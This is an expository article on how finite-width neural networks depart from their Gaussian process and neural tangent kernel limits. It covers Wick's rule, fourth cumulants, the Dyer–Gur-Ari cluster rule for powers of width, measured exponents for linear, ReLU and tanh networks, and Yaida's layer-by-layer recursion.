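# How finite-width neural networks depart from the Gaussian process and neural tangent kernel limits

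## What infinite width gives, and what it leaves out

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, built from layers of simple units called neurons. Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks are hard to analyse exactly, but they become simpler when the number of neurons in each hidden layer (the width, n) goes to infinity while the number of hidden layers (the depth, L) stays fixed. In this limit, the outputs before training form a Gaussian process, which means that over random choices of the parameters, the outputs for any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. During training by gradient descent, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed function of pairs of inputs, determines how the outputs change.

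At finite width both statements are approximations. To rely on them for a particular network, one must calculate how far its outputs are from Gaussian and how far its NTK is from fixed, given the depth L, the width n, the activation function and the variances of the initial parameters. The usual method is to expand in powers of 1/n around infinite width and keep only the first-order correction, the term proportional to 1/n. A large n does not guarantee that this is enough, because the relative size of successive terms depends on the ratio L/n, according to Roberts and Yaida (2021) in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. Five hidden layers of 100 neurons give a ratio of 0.05, while a hundred such layers give 1, which is well outside the range where a first-order correction suffices.

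### The network and its random start

In a fully connected network every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the signals from the layer below. This sum is the neuron's preactivation, $z$. For an input $x$ with $n_0$ components,

$$z^{(1)}_i(x)=b^{(1)}_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}W^{(1)}_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad z^{(\ell+1)}_i(x)=b^{(\ell+1)}_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big).$$

The activation function σ acts on each preactivation separately, and the output is $z^{(L+1)}$, the weighted sum after the last hidden layer. (Some papers include the output layer in L, so their L is larger by one.)

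Every weight starts as an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance $C_W/n$, or $C_W/n_0$ in the first layer. Biases have variance $C_b$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the preactivations at a stable size, because with a fixed weight variance, the variance of a sum of $n$ terms would grow in proportion to $n$. One example used in practice is a network with the ReLU activation $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, width 100, $C_W=2$ and no biases. After the first layer, its weights have variance 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14.

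### Why the outputs become Gaussian

Radford Neal gave a short argument for the case of one hidden layer in the 1990s. The output is a sum of n terms, one per hidden neuron. The terms are independent and identically distributed, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, provided each term has finite variance.

Deeper networks need more care, because neurons in the second hidden layer all depend on the same neurons in the first and so are not independent of one another. The proof by Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, deals with this by holding the preactivations of layer ℓ fixed. Given those values, the neurons of layer ℓ+1 are independent, and each is approximately Gaussian when n is large. If the weights themselves are Gaussian, each is exactly Gaussian at any width, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017),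 in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, point out. Its variance is

$$\Sigma(x)=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big)^2 .$$

This variance, Σ, is itself random because it depends on the weights in earlier layers. But it is an average over n neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its mean as n grows, and the distribution becomes an ordinary Gaussian. The hard part of Hanin's proof is showing that neurons within a layer depend on each other weakly enough for that law to apply.

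At finite width Σ is still random, and with Gaussian weights this randomness is the only reason the outputs are not Gaussian. In a ReLU network with a single hidden layer whose preactivations have variance K, the squared activation has mean K/2 and variance 5K²/4. With 100 hidden units, twice the average squared activation has mean K and standard deviation $K\sqrt{5/100}$, or about 22% of K. Two networks drawn from the same distribution can therefore differ noticeably in the scale of their outputs.

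Published proofs differ in how they take the limit. Lee and colleagues' main argument sends the layer widths to infinity one after another, so each layer already has Gaussian inputs when its width goes to infinity. No real network is built that way, and taking the limits in sequence hides the effects that matter at finite width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) lets all the layers grow together. Its theorem holds for any activation function that grows no faster than linearly, including ReLU. Hanin's theorem also allows non-Gaussian weights, though the biases must still be Gaussian.

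Replacing the random average by its mean gives a recursion for the Gaussian process kernel K(x,x′), the covariance of the outputs for two inputs at infinite width:

$$K^{(1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{n_0},\qquad K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(u')\big].$$

Here u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances that $K^{(\ell)}$ assigns to x and x′. For ReLU without biases the average has a closed form. When x = x′ it equals half of $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$, so $C_W=2$ keeps the variance the same in every layer. For two different inputs, let $\theta_\ell$ be the angle whose cosine is their correlation in layer ℓ. With $C_W=2$ the angle obeys

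$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sin\theta_\ell+(\pi-\theta_\ell)\cos\theta_\ell\Big).$$

Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0, which rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three hidden layers. As depth increases further, the correlation tends to 1, and the network becomes less able to distinguish inputs.

### Moments, cumulants and Wick's rule

Measuring a departure from Gaussian behaviour takes some vocabulary. A moment is the average of a product of random variables, such as $\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]$. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the covariances $K_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$ fix all the moments through Wick's rule, which statisticians call Isserlis' theorem. One splits the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiplies the covariances within each splitting, and adds the results. Four variables have three splittings:

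$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]=K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}.$$

Six variables have fifteen, and any odd number gives zero. If all four variables are the same, the rule reduces to the familiar $\mathbb{E}[z^4]=3K^2$.

In another special case, where $z_3=z_1$ and $z_4=z_2$, the rule gives $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2z_2^2]=K_{11}K_{22}+2K_{12}^2$. We can check this by writing $z_2=(K_{12}/K_{11})\,z_1+w$, where $w$ is independent of $z_1$ and has variance $K_{22}-K_{12}^2/K_{11}$. Averaging $z_1^2z_2^2$ then gives $3K_{12}^2+K_{11}K_{22}-K_{12}^2$, which is the same result. For two unit-variance outputs with correlation 0.32, the average is about 1.20, compared with 1 for independent outputs.

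A cumulant is the part of a moment that lower-order moments do not account for. Physicists call it a connected correlator. For variables whose odd moments vanish, the fourth cumulant is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_3z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_3]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_4]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_3].$$

By Wick's rule, every cumulant of order above two is zero for a Gaussian, so these cumulants are a natural measure of non-Gaussianity.

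The fourth cumulant can be nonzero because the variance Σ is random. Given Σ, a preactivation z is Gaussian with fourth moment 3Σ². Averaging over Σ gives a fourth cumulant of $3\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma^2]-3\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma]^2$, which is three times the variance of Σ. This is never negative, so a finite network's outputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. Since the variance of Σ falls as 1/n, the fourth cumulant does too. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, proves that all higher cumulants are of order 1/n² or smaller. To first order in 1/n, the output distribution therefore differs from the infinite-width one only in its fourth cumulant and possibly its covariance. The coefficient of the fourth cumulant can be computed by a layer-by-layer recursion.

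### The neural tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes a network before training. For training, write f(x) for a single output and θ for the vector of all parameters. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, moves each parameter at the rate $d\theta_\mu/dt=-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_\mu$, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up an error ℓ over the training examples $(x_a,y_a)$. By the chain rule,

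$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_\mu\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\frac{d\theta_\mu}{dt}=-\sum_a\Theta(x,x_a)\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f(x_a)},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

Here ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of f(x) with respect to all the parameters. Θ is the NTK, which measures how much a parameter step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. With squared error, $\ell=\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the last factor in the equation for f is the remaining error $f(x_a)-y_a$.

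The equation holds at every width, but it is generally hard to solve because Θ depends on the parameters and changes with them. If Θ stayed constant, the outputs on the training set would follow $f(t)=y+e^{-\Theta t}(f(0)-y)$, where Θ is now a matrix over training inputs. The error along each eigenvector would decay exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this happens at infinite width. They write each weight as a unit-variance parameter multiplied by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and train that parameter. This keeps Θ finite as n grows. In the ordinary parametrization, the same dynamics require learning rates that depend on the width.

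At initialization, they proved, Θ converges to a deterministic kernel. Without biases, and with a general $C_W$, the recursion for it is

$$\Theta^{(1)}=K^{(1)},\qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')+C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(u')\big]\,\Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x').$$

The term $K^{(\ell+1)}$ comes from the newest layer of weights, and the other term comes from all the layers below it. By a further theorem, Θ keeps this value throughout training up to any fixed time T, as long as the accumulated training signal stays bounded, as it does in least-squares regression. This constant kernel is called the frozen NTK.

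The constancy theorem assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which ReLU lacks because of its kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues thought this assumption only made the proof easier. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) supports this view with an experiment on ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 2¹⁷ steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in Θ shrank roughly as 1/n. The same paper removes two other restrictions for squared error. Its theorem lets all the widths grow together, whereas Jacot and colleagues took them to infinity in sequence. It also covers all training times, provided the learning rate is below a threshold and the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue.

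K describes how outputs vary together across random networks before training, and Θ describes how training on one input changes the output at another. The table compares the two kernels for the ReLU example, using two inputs of equal length at right angles. All entries are in units of K(x,x).

| Hidden layers | K(x,x′) | Θ(x,x′) | Θ(x,x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 3 |
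| 3 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 4 |

K(x,x) stays at 1 while Θ(x,x) grows as L+1, because each layer of weights contributes an equal share.

The two kernels coincide when only the last layer is trained. Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that an infinitely wide network trained this way to convergence gives a sample from the exact Bayesian posterior of the Gaussian process. When all layers are trained, the outputs are still Gaussian across random initializations, but their mean depends on Θ and their covariance on both kernels. The resulting distribution is generally not the posterior of any Bayesian model.

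### What both limits omit

At finite width, two neurons in the same layer are dependent because they share the same random variance Σ. This dependence vanishes at infinite width. The average of the product of their preactivations, $z_1z_2$, is zero at every width, but the covariance of $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ equals the variance of Σ, which is positive and of order 1/n. When one neuron's preactivation is unusually large in magnitude, the other's tends to be as well. Neal's thesis treats two outputs of a finite network as independent because separate weights feed them, an error that Hanin notes.

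At infinite width, every random initialization also gives the same kernel Θ. Lee and colleagues found in their 2019 paper that in networks of finite width n, the kernel at initialization differs from its limit by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, while training changes it by only about $1/n$. At n = 100, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.1 and $1/n$ is 0.01, before any coefficients. Computing a particular network's own kernel at initialization therefore helps predict how that network will train, and in their experiments this kernel predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

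The most consequential omission from the infinite-width limit is feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training. At infinite width, the hidden preactivations for a given input do not change, so the network keeps the features its random initial weights produced, and the NTK stays fixed. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, say that only the last layer evolves. Taken literally, that conflicts with Jacot and colleagues, who remark that the lower layers do learn, because the vanishing changes in individual hidden activations add up to a finite effect on the output. The ReLU kernel supports their account, since with three hidden layers, three quarters of Θ(x,x) comes from weights below the last layer.

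Infinite-width networks predict better than finite ones in some cases and worse in others. In 2017, Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with trained, fully connected finite networks. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best ReLU process classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best ReLU network. Later work found that some finite convolutional networks, which are designed for images, outperformed their infinite-width versions. Even where it predicts well, an infinite-width network is a poor description of a finite network whose features change. It also cannot reproduce another observed fact that Roberts and Yaida stress, that the trained function depends on the learning algorithm.

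### The two papers of 2019

Before 2019, finite-width results for deep networks covered only a few special quantities in linear and ReLU networks. Two papers in 2019 took different approaches to the general case. Yaida computed the distribution of the outputs at initialization. He tracked the covariance and the fourth cumulant from layer to layer, which gives their actual values to first order for any activation function. Hanin credits him as the first to explain systematically how to do this for arbitrary depth and width. Yaida left corrections to the NTK for future work.

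To study training, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, considered averages of products of the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the parameters. Using Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organize Gaussian averages, they gave a rule that bounds how fast any such average shrinks as the width n grows. The rule gives the power of n but not the coefficient. It is a conjecture in general, but they proved it for linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal, and for smooth activations with one hidden layer, and they tested it numerically on other networks. They concluded from it that the expected change in the NTK during training is of order 1/n, where Jacot and colleagues' analysis had given $n^{-1/2}$. They also gave the first-order correction to the trained output in terms of derivatives that one can compute from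 the network at initialization.

Guillen and colleagues later combined the two approaches. Their diagrams give both the powers of width and the coefficients, for the NTK as well as the preactivations. Their first-order corrections at initialization match the statistics of sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

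## Finding how fast a correction shrinks with width

The rule Dyer and Gur-Ari proposed applies to averages of products of the output and its parameter derivatives, such as the covariance of two outputs or the mean of the NTK. It gives an exponent s such that the average is at most of order $n^s$ as the width n grows at fixed depth. One can therefore leave terms with s = −2 out of a calculation of the first-order correction before evaluating them, and keep those with s = −1, which can contribute.

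### Counting clusters

The rule applies when every parameter index in the formula appears exactly twice and the formula sums over it. Write $f_a$ for $f(x_a)$, $\partial_\mu$ for the derivative with respect to the parameter $\theta_\mu$, and $\partial_{\mu\nu}$ for the second derivative with respect to $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_\nu$. An example is then

$$C=\sum_{\mu,\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[f_4\;\partial_{\mu\nu}f_1\;\partial_\mu f_2\;\partial_\nu f_3\big],$$

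which appears in the rate at which the NTK starts to change during training. Each factor is a derivative tensor, the full array of k-th derivatives of the output at one input. The output itself counts as a derivative tensor with k = 0. The procedure has four steps.

1. Count the factors and call their number m. If m is odd the average is zero, because reversing the sign of all the output weights leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the product.
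2. Draw a point for each factor, and join two points if their factors share a summed index.
3. Count the connected groups of points, called clusters. Let $n_e$ be the number of clusters with an even number of points and $n_o$ the number with an odd number of points.
4. The average is at most of order $n^s$, where

$$s=n_e+\frac{n_o}{2}-\frac{m}{2}.$$

In the example, the second-derivative tensor shares μ with the gradient at $x_2$ and ν with the gradient at $x_3$, so these three factors form one cluster. The output at $x_4$ forms a cluster by itself. With m = 4, $n_e=0$ and $n_o=2$, the exponent is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The covariance of two outputs has two isolated points, so its exponent is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The mean NTK has one cluster of two points, so its exponent is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Both quantities therefore stay bounded as n grows, as the infinite-width theory requires.

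The sum is quicker to do cluster by cluster, because each cluster contributes to the exponent separately. A cluster of one or two points adds no factor of 1/n, a cluster of three or four points multiplies the result by 1/n, and a cluster of five or six multiplies it by 1/n².

### Where the powers of n come from

The rule is easiest to derive for a network with one hidden layer, no activation function and a single number x as input:

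$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_iU_i\,x .$$

The weights $U_i$ and $V_i$ are independent Gaussians with unit variance. Since the output is now a sum of products of Gaussian weights, Wick's rule applies to the weights directly. Their covariances are $\mathbb{E}[V_iV_j]=\mathbb{E}[U_iU_j]=\delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For two outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)]=\frac{x_1x_2}{n}\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}=x_1x_2 .$$

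The Feynman diagram for this average has a point for each output and a line for each pair of weights that Wick's rule matches. Here, a V line and a U line connect two points and form a loop. Each point contributes $n^{-1/2}$, from the factor in front of the network. Each loop contributes $n$, because the δ's set all the neuron indices around the loop equal, leaving one sum over $n$ neurons. Two points and one loop therefore give $n^{-1}\cdot n=1$.

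With four outputs there are three ways to pair the V's and three ways to pair the U's, which makes nine diagrams. In three of them the U's pair in the same way as the V's. The picture then consists of two separate loops with two points on each, and its size is $n^{-2}\cdot n^2=1$. In the other six diagrams the pairings differ. Suppose the V lines join 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, while the U lines join 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Following the lines leads from 1 to 2, then to 4, to 3 and back to 1. All four points lie on one loop, so the diagram is of order $n^{-2}\cdot n=1/n$. The sum of the nine diagrams, which Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, also work out, is

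$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)f(x_3)f(x_4)]=\Big(3+\frac{6}{n}\Big)\,x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

The 3 is the Gaussian value, and the 6/n from the connected diagrams is the fourth cumulant. The random variance Σ gives the same cumulant, which is three times the variance of Σ. In this network Σ is the average of $U_i^2x^2$ over the neurons and its variance is $2x^4/n$, so the fourth cumulant is $6x^4/n$. At n = 100 the excess kurtosis is 0.06.

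The cluster count alone does not show that the fourth cumulant shrinks with width. It gives s = 0 for four outputs because it bounds the whole average, including the Gaussian part, which does not shrink. To find the order of a cumulant, one has to keep only the connected diagrams. A single loop through m points is of order $n^{1-m/2}$, so the sixth cumulant is of order 1/n² and the eighth 1/n³.

Derivatives fit into the same picture. Differentiating $V_i$ with respect to $V_k$ gives $\delta_{ik}$, and differentiating $V_j$ with respect to $V_k$ gives $\delta_{jk}$. Summing the product over k gives

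$$\sum_k\delta_{ik}\,\delta_{jk}=\delta_{ij},$$

which is also the covariance of $V_i$ and $V_j$. A pair of derivatives with a summed index therefore has the same effect as a pairing of two weights, except that this pairing is compulsory. Every diagram that contributes must contain a line between any two points that share an index, so the points of a cluster always lie in the same connected piece. Each point also has exactly one V line, which means that a connected piece always has an even number of points. An even cluster can form a piece by itself, but an odd cluster has to join another odd cluster. There are then at most $n_e+n_o/2$ pieces. Each piece is a loop worth n, the m points are together worth $n^{-m/2}$, and multiplying these gives the rule. For the example C above, the exact value in this network is $2x_1x_2x_3x_4/n$, in line with the exponent −1.

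### Deeper linear networks

In a network with L hidden layers, the weights between two hidden layers carry two neuron indices, and their covariance $\mathbb{E}[W_{ij}W_{kl}]=\delta_{ik}\delta_{jl}$ contains two δ's. Dyer and Gur-Ari therefore represent each such covariance with a double line, one strand for each index, a notation Gerard 't Hooft introduced in 1974 in a theory of the strong nuclear force. The strands again form closed loops, each of which contributes a factor of n. Every output now carries a factor of $n^{-L/2}$, so a diagram with m points and l loops is of order $n^{\,l-Lm/2}$.

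For four outputs and two hidden layers, there are 27 diagrams. Three are of order 1, twelve of order 1/n and twelve of order 1/n².

A theorem from topology limits the number of loops at any depth. The loops in a connected double-line diagram are the faces of a surface with at least one boundary. For such a surface, the number of points minus lines plus faces is at most 1. A diagram with v points has (L+1)v/2 lines, so it has at most 1 + (L−1)v/2 loops. Subtracting Lv/2 from the number of loops gives a power of the width of at most 1 − v/2, which does not depend on L. A connected piece in a deep linear network therefore obeys the same bound as one in a network with one hidden layer, and the cluster count carries over.

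### Measured exponents

Networks with activation functions are harder to analyze because the signals inside them are not Gaussian, so Wick's rule does not apply directly. Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the rule on networks with three hidden layers and either no activation (a linear network), ReLU or the smooth function tanh. They computed six averages at seven widths from 2⁷ to 2¹³, using 1,000 random initializations at each width, and fitted a power of n. The table gives the fitted exponents, with repeated indices implying a sum.

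| Quantity averaged | Cluster sizes | Bound s | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1f_2$ | 1, 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.003 | −0.02 |
| $f_1f_2f_3f_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| $\partial_\mu f_1\,\partial_\mu f_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\partial_\mu f_1\,\partial_\nu f_2\,\partial_{\mu\nu}f_3\,f_4$ | 3, 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| $\partial_\mu f_1\,\partial_\nu f_2\,\partial_\rho f_3\,\partial_{\mu\nu\rho}f_4$ | 4 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
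| $\partial_\mu f_1\,\partial_\nu f_2\,\partial_{\mu\nu}f_3\,\partial_\rho f_4\,\partial_\sigma f_5\,\partial_{\rho\sigma}f_6$ | 3, 3 | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

No fitted exponent exceeds its bound by more than the scatter of the fits, and in five of the six rows the bound is tight for all three networks. In the remaining row, the average with a third derivative, the bound is tight only for tanh, where the average shrinks as 1/n. For linear and ReLU networks it shrinks as 1/n².

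Every bound also held when the experiment was repeated with weights of +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian ones. But the tanh exponent for the third-derivative average changed from −0.98 to −2.02, so whether a bound is tight may depend on the distribution of the weights as well as on the activation.

A quantity with a small average can still be large in a particular network, because large positive and negative values could cancel in the average. To rule this out, Dyer and Gur-Ari applied the rule to the square of the quantity and found that the quantity's variance is at most of order $n^{2s}$. This bound is too weak to be useful for the NTK, where $s = 0$, because it would allow the kernel to differ between infinitely wide networks.

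Aitken and Gur-Ari improved the bound on the variance to $n^{2s-1}$ for quantities whose clusters are all even. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, and the subtraction removes every diagram with no line between the two copies of the quantity. In the remaining diagrams, at least one line merges an even cluster from one copy with an even cluster from the other, which leaves one fewer connected piece and lowers the bound by a factor of n. Odd clusters have to merge with other clusters anyway, so a line joining them across the copies gives no such reduction. For the NTK the improved bound is 1/n, and the measured exponents were −0.995 for tanh and −1.01 for sigmoid. The kernel of a random network therefore deviates from its mean by about $n^{-1/2}$, the spread that Lee and colleagues observed.

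### Why ReLU networks can beat the bound

In a linear network the output is linear in each weight matrix, so differentiating twice with respect to the same matrix gives zero. A third derivative can be nonzero only if its three indices belong to three different matrices. With two hidden layers there are just three matrices, U, W and V, so the third-derivative tensor must connect to the three gradients by one U line, one W line and one V line, in some order. This leaves only one way to pair the remaining weights, and each hidden layer then contributes a single loop. With two loops and four points, the diagram scales as $n^{2-4}=n^{-2}$.

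A smooth activation allows repeated derivatives with respect to the same weight. In a network with one hidden layer and input x = 1, the third derivative of the output with respect to $U_i$ is $n^{-1/2}V_i\,\sigma'''(U_i)$. Multiplying by three gradients, each equal to $n^{-1/2}V_i\,\sigma'(U_i)$, and summing over neurons gives

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^4\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'''(U_i)\,\sigma'(U_i)^3\big]=\frac{3}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'''(U)\,\sigma'(U)^3\big],$$

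which is of order 1/n. Aitken and Gur-Ari trace the difference to terms of this type. In a network with two hidden layers, the activation σ(z) = z² and inputs of 1, they found a single term of this type worth 64/n.

The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, and a random preactivation falls exactly on the kink with probability zero. The repeated derivatives therefore vanish, and the exponent is the same as for a linear network. Aitken and Gur-Ari's measurements on six activations agree with this. The third-derivative exponents were −0.99, −1.01 and −1.01 for the smooth functions tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They were −2.03, −2.00 and −2.01 for linear, ReLU and hard-sigmoid networks, whose activations are piecewise linear.

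Before any coefficients, the third-derivative average carries a factor of 0.0001 in the ReLU example with n = 100, compared with 0.01 in a tanh network of the same width. The kinks still can't be ignored in training, because a gradient step may carry a neuron across its kink, and derivatives at the starting point contain no information about that. *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks* (Littwin, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the Taylor expansion of a training step as only approximate for piecewise-linear activations.

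### Proofs and extensions

Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the rule for linear networks of any depth and for two nonlinear cases, each with a special feature that makes the linear argument work. When all inputs to a ReLU network are the same, one can treat the pattern of active and inactive neurons as statistically independent of the weights, with each neuron active with probability ½. The weights then average as in a linear network, and the pattern contributes only a bounded factor. The proof fails for two different inputs because this independence no longer holds.

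In a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, the output weights lie outside the activation function, so Wick's rule still applies to them. Applying it leaves an average for each neuron that does not depend on the width n.

Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the rule for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activations. If σ is a polynomial, the output is a sum of products of weights, so Wick's rule applies. Their proof builds each diagram by adding one matched pair of weights at a time and shows that the power of n never exceeds the number of connected pieces minus m/2. The theorem allows different inputs and polynomials of any degree, so it covers Taylor polynomials of tanh or sigmoid of any finite order. It does not cover tanh itself, because the proof does not control the remaining terms of the series.

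For piecewise-linear activations, Littwin and colleagues obtained a sharper result for one family of quantities, formed by summing the indices of the r-th derivative tensor of the output at one input against r gradients. They showed that these quantities scale as $n^{-(r-1)}$ for r ≥ 1. At r = 3 this gives the n⁻² seen in the ReLU experiments, and at r = 5 it gives n⁻⁴, where a cluster of six points would guarantee only n⁻². They call this a partial solution of the conjecture. One reason it is only partial is that they prove convergence in distribution, which describes typical networks but does not bound the mean, because rare networks with very large values could still dominate the average.

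The theory is more complete for quantities that don't involve parameter derivatives. A theorem in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) gives sharp powers of 1/n for preactivation cumulants of every order. *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) uses another kind of graph expansion to derive the Gaussian process limit and the convergence of the NTK, and extends the method to non-Gaussian and sparse weights.

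Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, conjectured that the formula for s also holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. The width n is then the number of channels, the separate signals that a layer computes at each position. The conjecture also covers networks with skip connections, which add a layer's signal to a later layer, and with global average pooling, which averages over all positions.

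They proved this for deep linear networks and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. In the linear case, they wrote the convolutional network as a sum of fully connected networks that share weights, one for each choice of position within the filters. The number of terms depends on the size of the filters and the image but not on n, so the sum scales with the same power of n as its largest term.

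For deep nonlinear convolutional networks, the evidence is numerical. Andreassen and Dyer fitted the mean initial rate of change of the NTK to $n^{-\alpha}$, using 100 initializations and n from 16 to 512 channels. The predicted α is 1. With three hidden layers, they found α between 0.96 and 0.99 for tanh and between 1.03 and 1.08 for ReLU. They warn that a convincing test often needs far more than 32 channels, because terms of higher order in 1/n distort the fit at small n.

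The literature survey in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) still describes the original rule as proved in some cases and consistent with experiment in every case examined. For deep networks with ReLU and different inputs, or with tanh, the rule remains a conjecture with good numerical support.

### A power without a coefficient

The rule does not give the coefficient of the power of n, which can vary a good deal between networks with the same exponent. With one hidden layer and no biases, the excess kurtosis of the output is 6/n for a linear network, 15/n for ReLU and 32/n for σ(z) = z². At n = 100 these are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.32. Depth also affects the coefficient. Adding a second hidden layer to the linear network doubles the number of diagrams of order 1/n from six to twelve, although the exponent stays at −1.

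The sign of the coefficient can't be read from the rate either, and it can determine whether a finite network does better or worse than its infinite-width limit. Andreassen and Dyer trained convolutional tanh networks with four hidden layers to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 images, and compared each with a linearized model whose NTK stays fixed. The finite networks had lower test loss after 280 steps, but the linearized model had lower test loss after 10,000. At both times the gap shrank as 1/n.

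Yarotsky and colleagues could not use the rule in their own study of gradient flow because they wanted to follow the loss over long training times, which requires the exact constants in the leading terms. Diagrams can supply these constants if their rules track more than powers of n, as *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (2023) does for the statistics of neurons at initialization and Guillen and colleagues do for the NTK.

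## Computing the departure from a Gaussian layer by layer

Counting powers of n shows how fast the fourth cumulant of the outputs shrinks as n grows. Yaida's method finds its size in a particular network by computing the covariance and fourth cumulant of each layer from those of the previous layer. The method is based on the random covariance Σ, which is the only source of non-Gaussian behaviour when the weights are Gaussian.

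### The random covariance

For two inputs $x_a$ and $x_b$, the covariance of a preactivation in layer ℓ+1, given the values in layer ℓ, is

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}_{ab}=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_a)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_b)\big).$$

Preactivations of different neurons have covariance zero, because separate weights feed them. Now take four preactivations $z_1,\dots,z_4$ in layer ℓ+1, where $z_k$ belongs to neuron $i_k$ and input $x_k$. With layer ℓ held fixed, Wick's rule gives

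$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_1z_2z_3z_4\,\big|\,z^{(\ell)}\big]=\delta_{i_1i_2}\delta_{i_3i_4}\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34}+\delta_{i_1i_3}\delta_{i_2i_4}\Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24}+\delta_{i_1i_4}\delta_{i_2i_3}\Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}.$$

Averaging over layer ℓ turns $\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34}$ into $\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34}]$. To get the cumulant we subtract $\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_3z_4]$, which equals $\delta_{i_1i_2}\delta_{i_3i_4}\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{12}]\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{34}]$. The difference is a covariance, and the other two terms work the same way. The fourth cumulant is therefore

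$$\delta_{i_1i_2}\delta_{i_3i_4}\mathrm{Cov}(\Sigma_{12},\Sigma_{34})+\delta_{i_1i_3}\delta_{i_2i_4}\mathrm{Cov}(\Sigma_{13},\Sigma_{24})+\delta_{i_1i_4}\delta_{i_2i_3}\mathrm{Cov}(\Sigma_{14},\Sigma_{23}).$$

This holds exactly at every width. Nica and Ortmann (2026) extend it to all orders in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*. The cumulant of 2k preactivations is a sum over the ways of splitting them into pairs, and each splitting contributes a k-th cumulant of entries of Σ.

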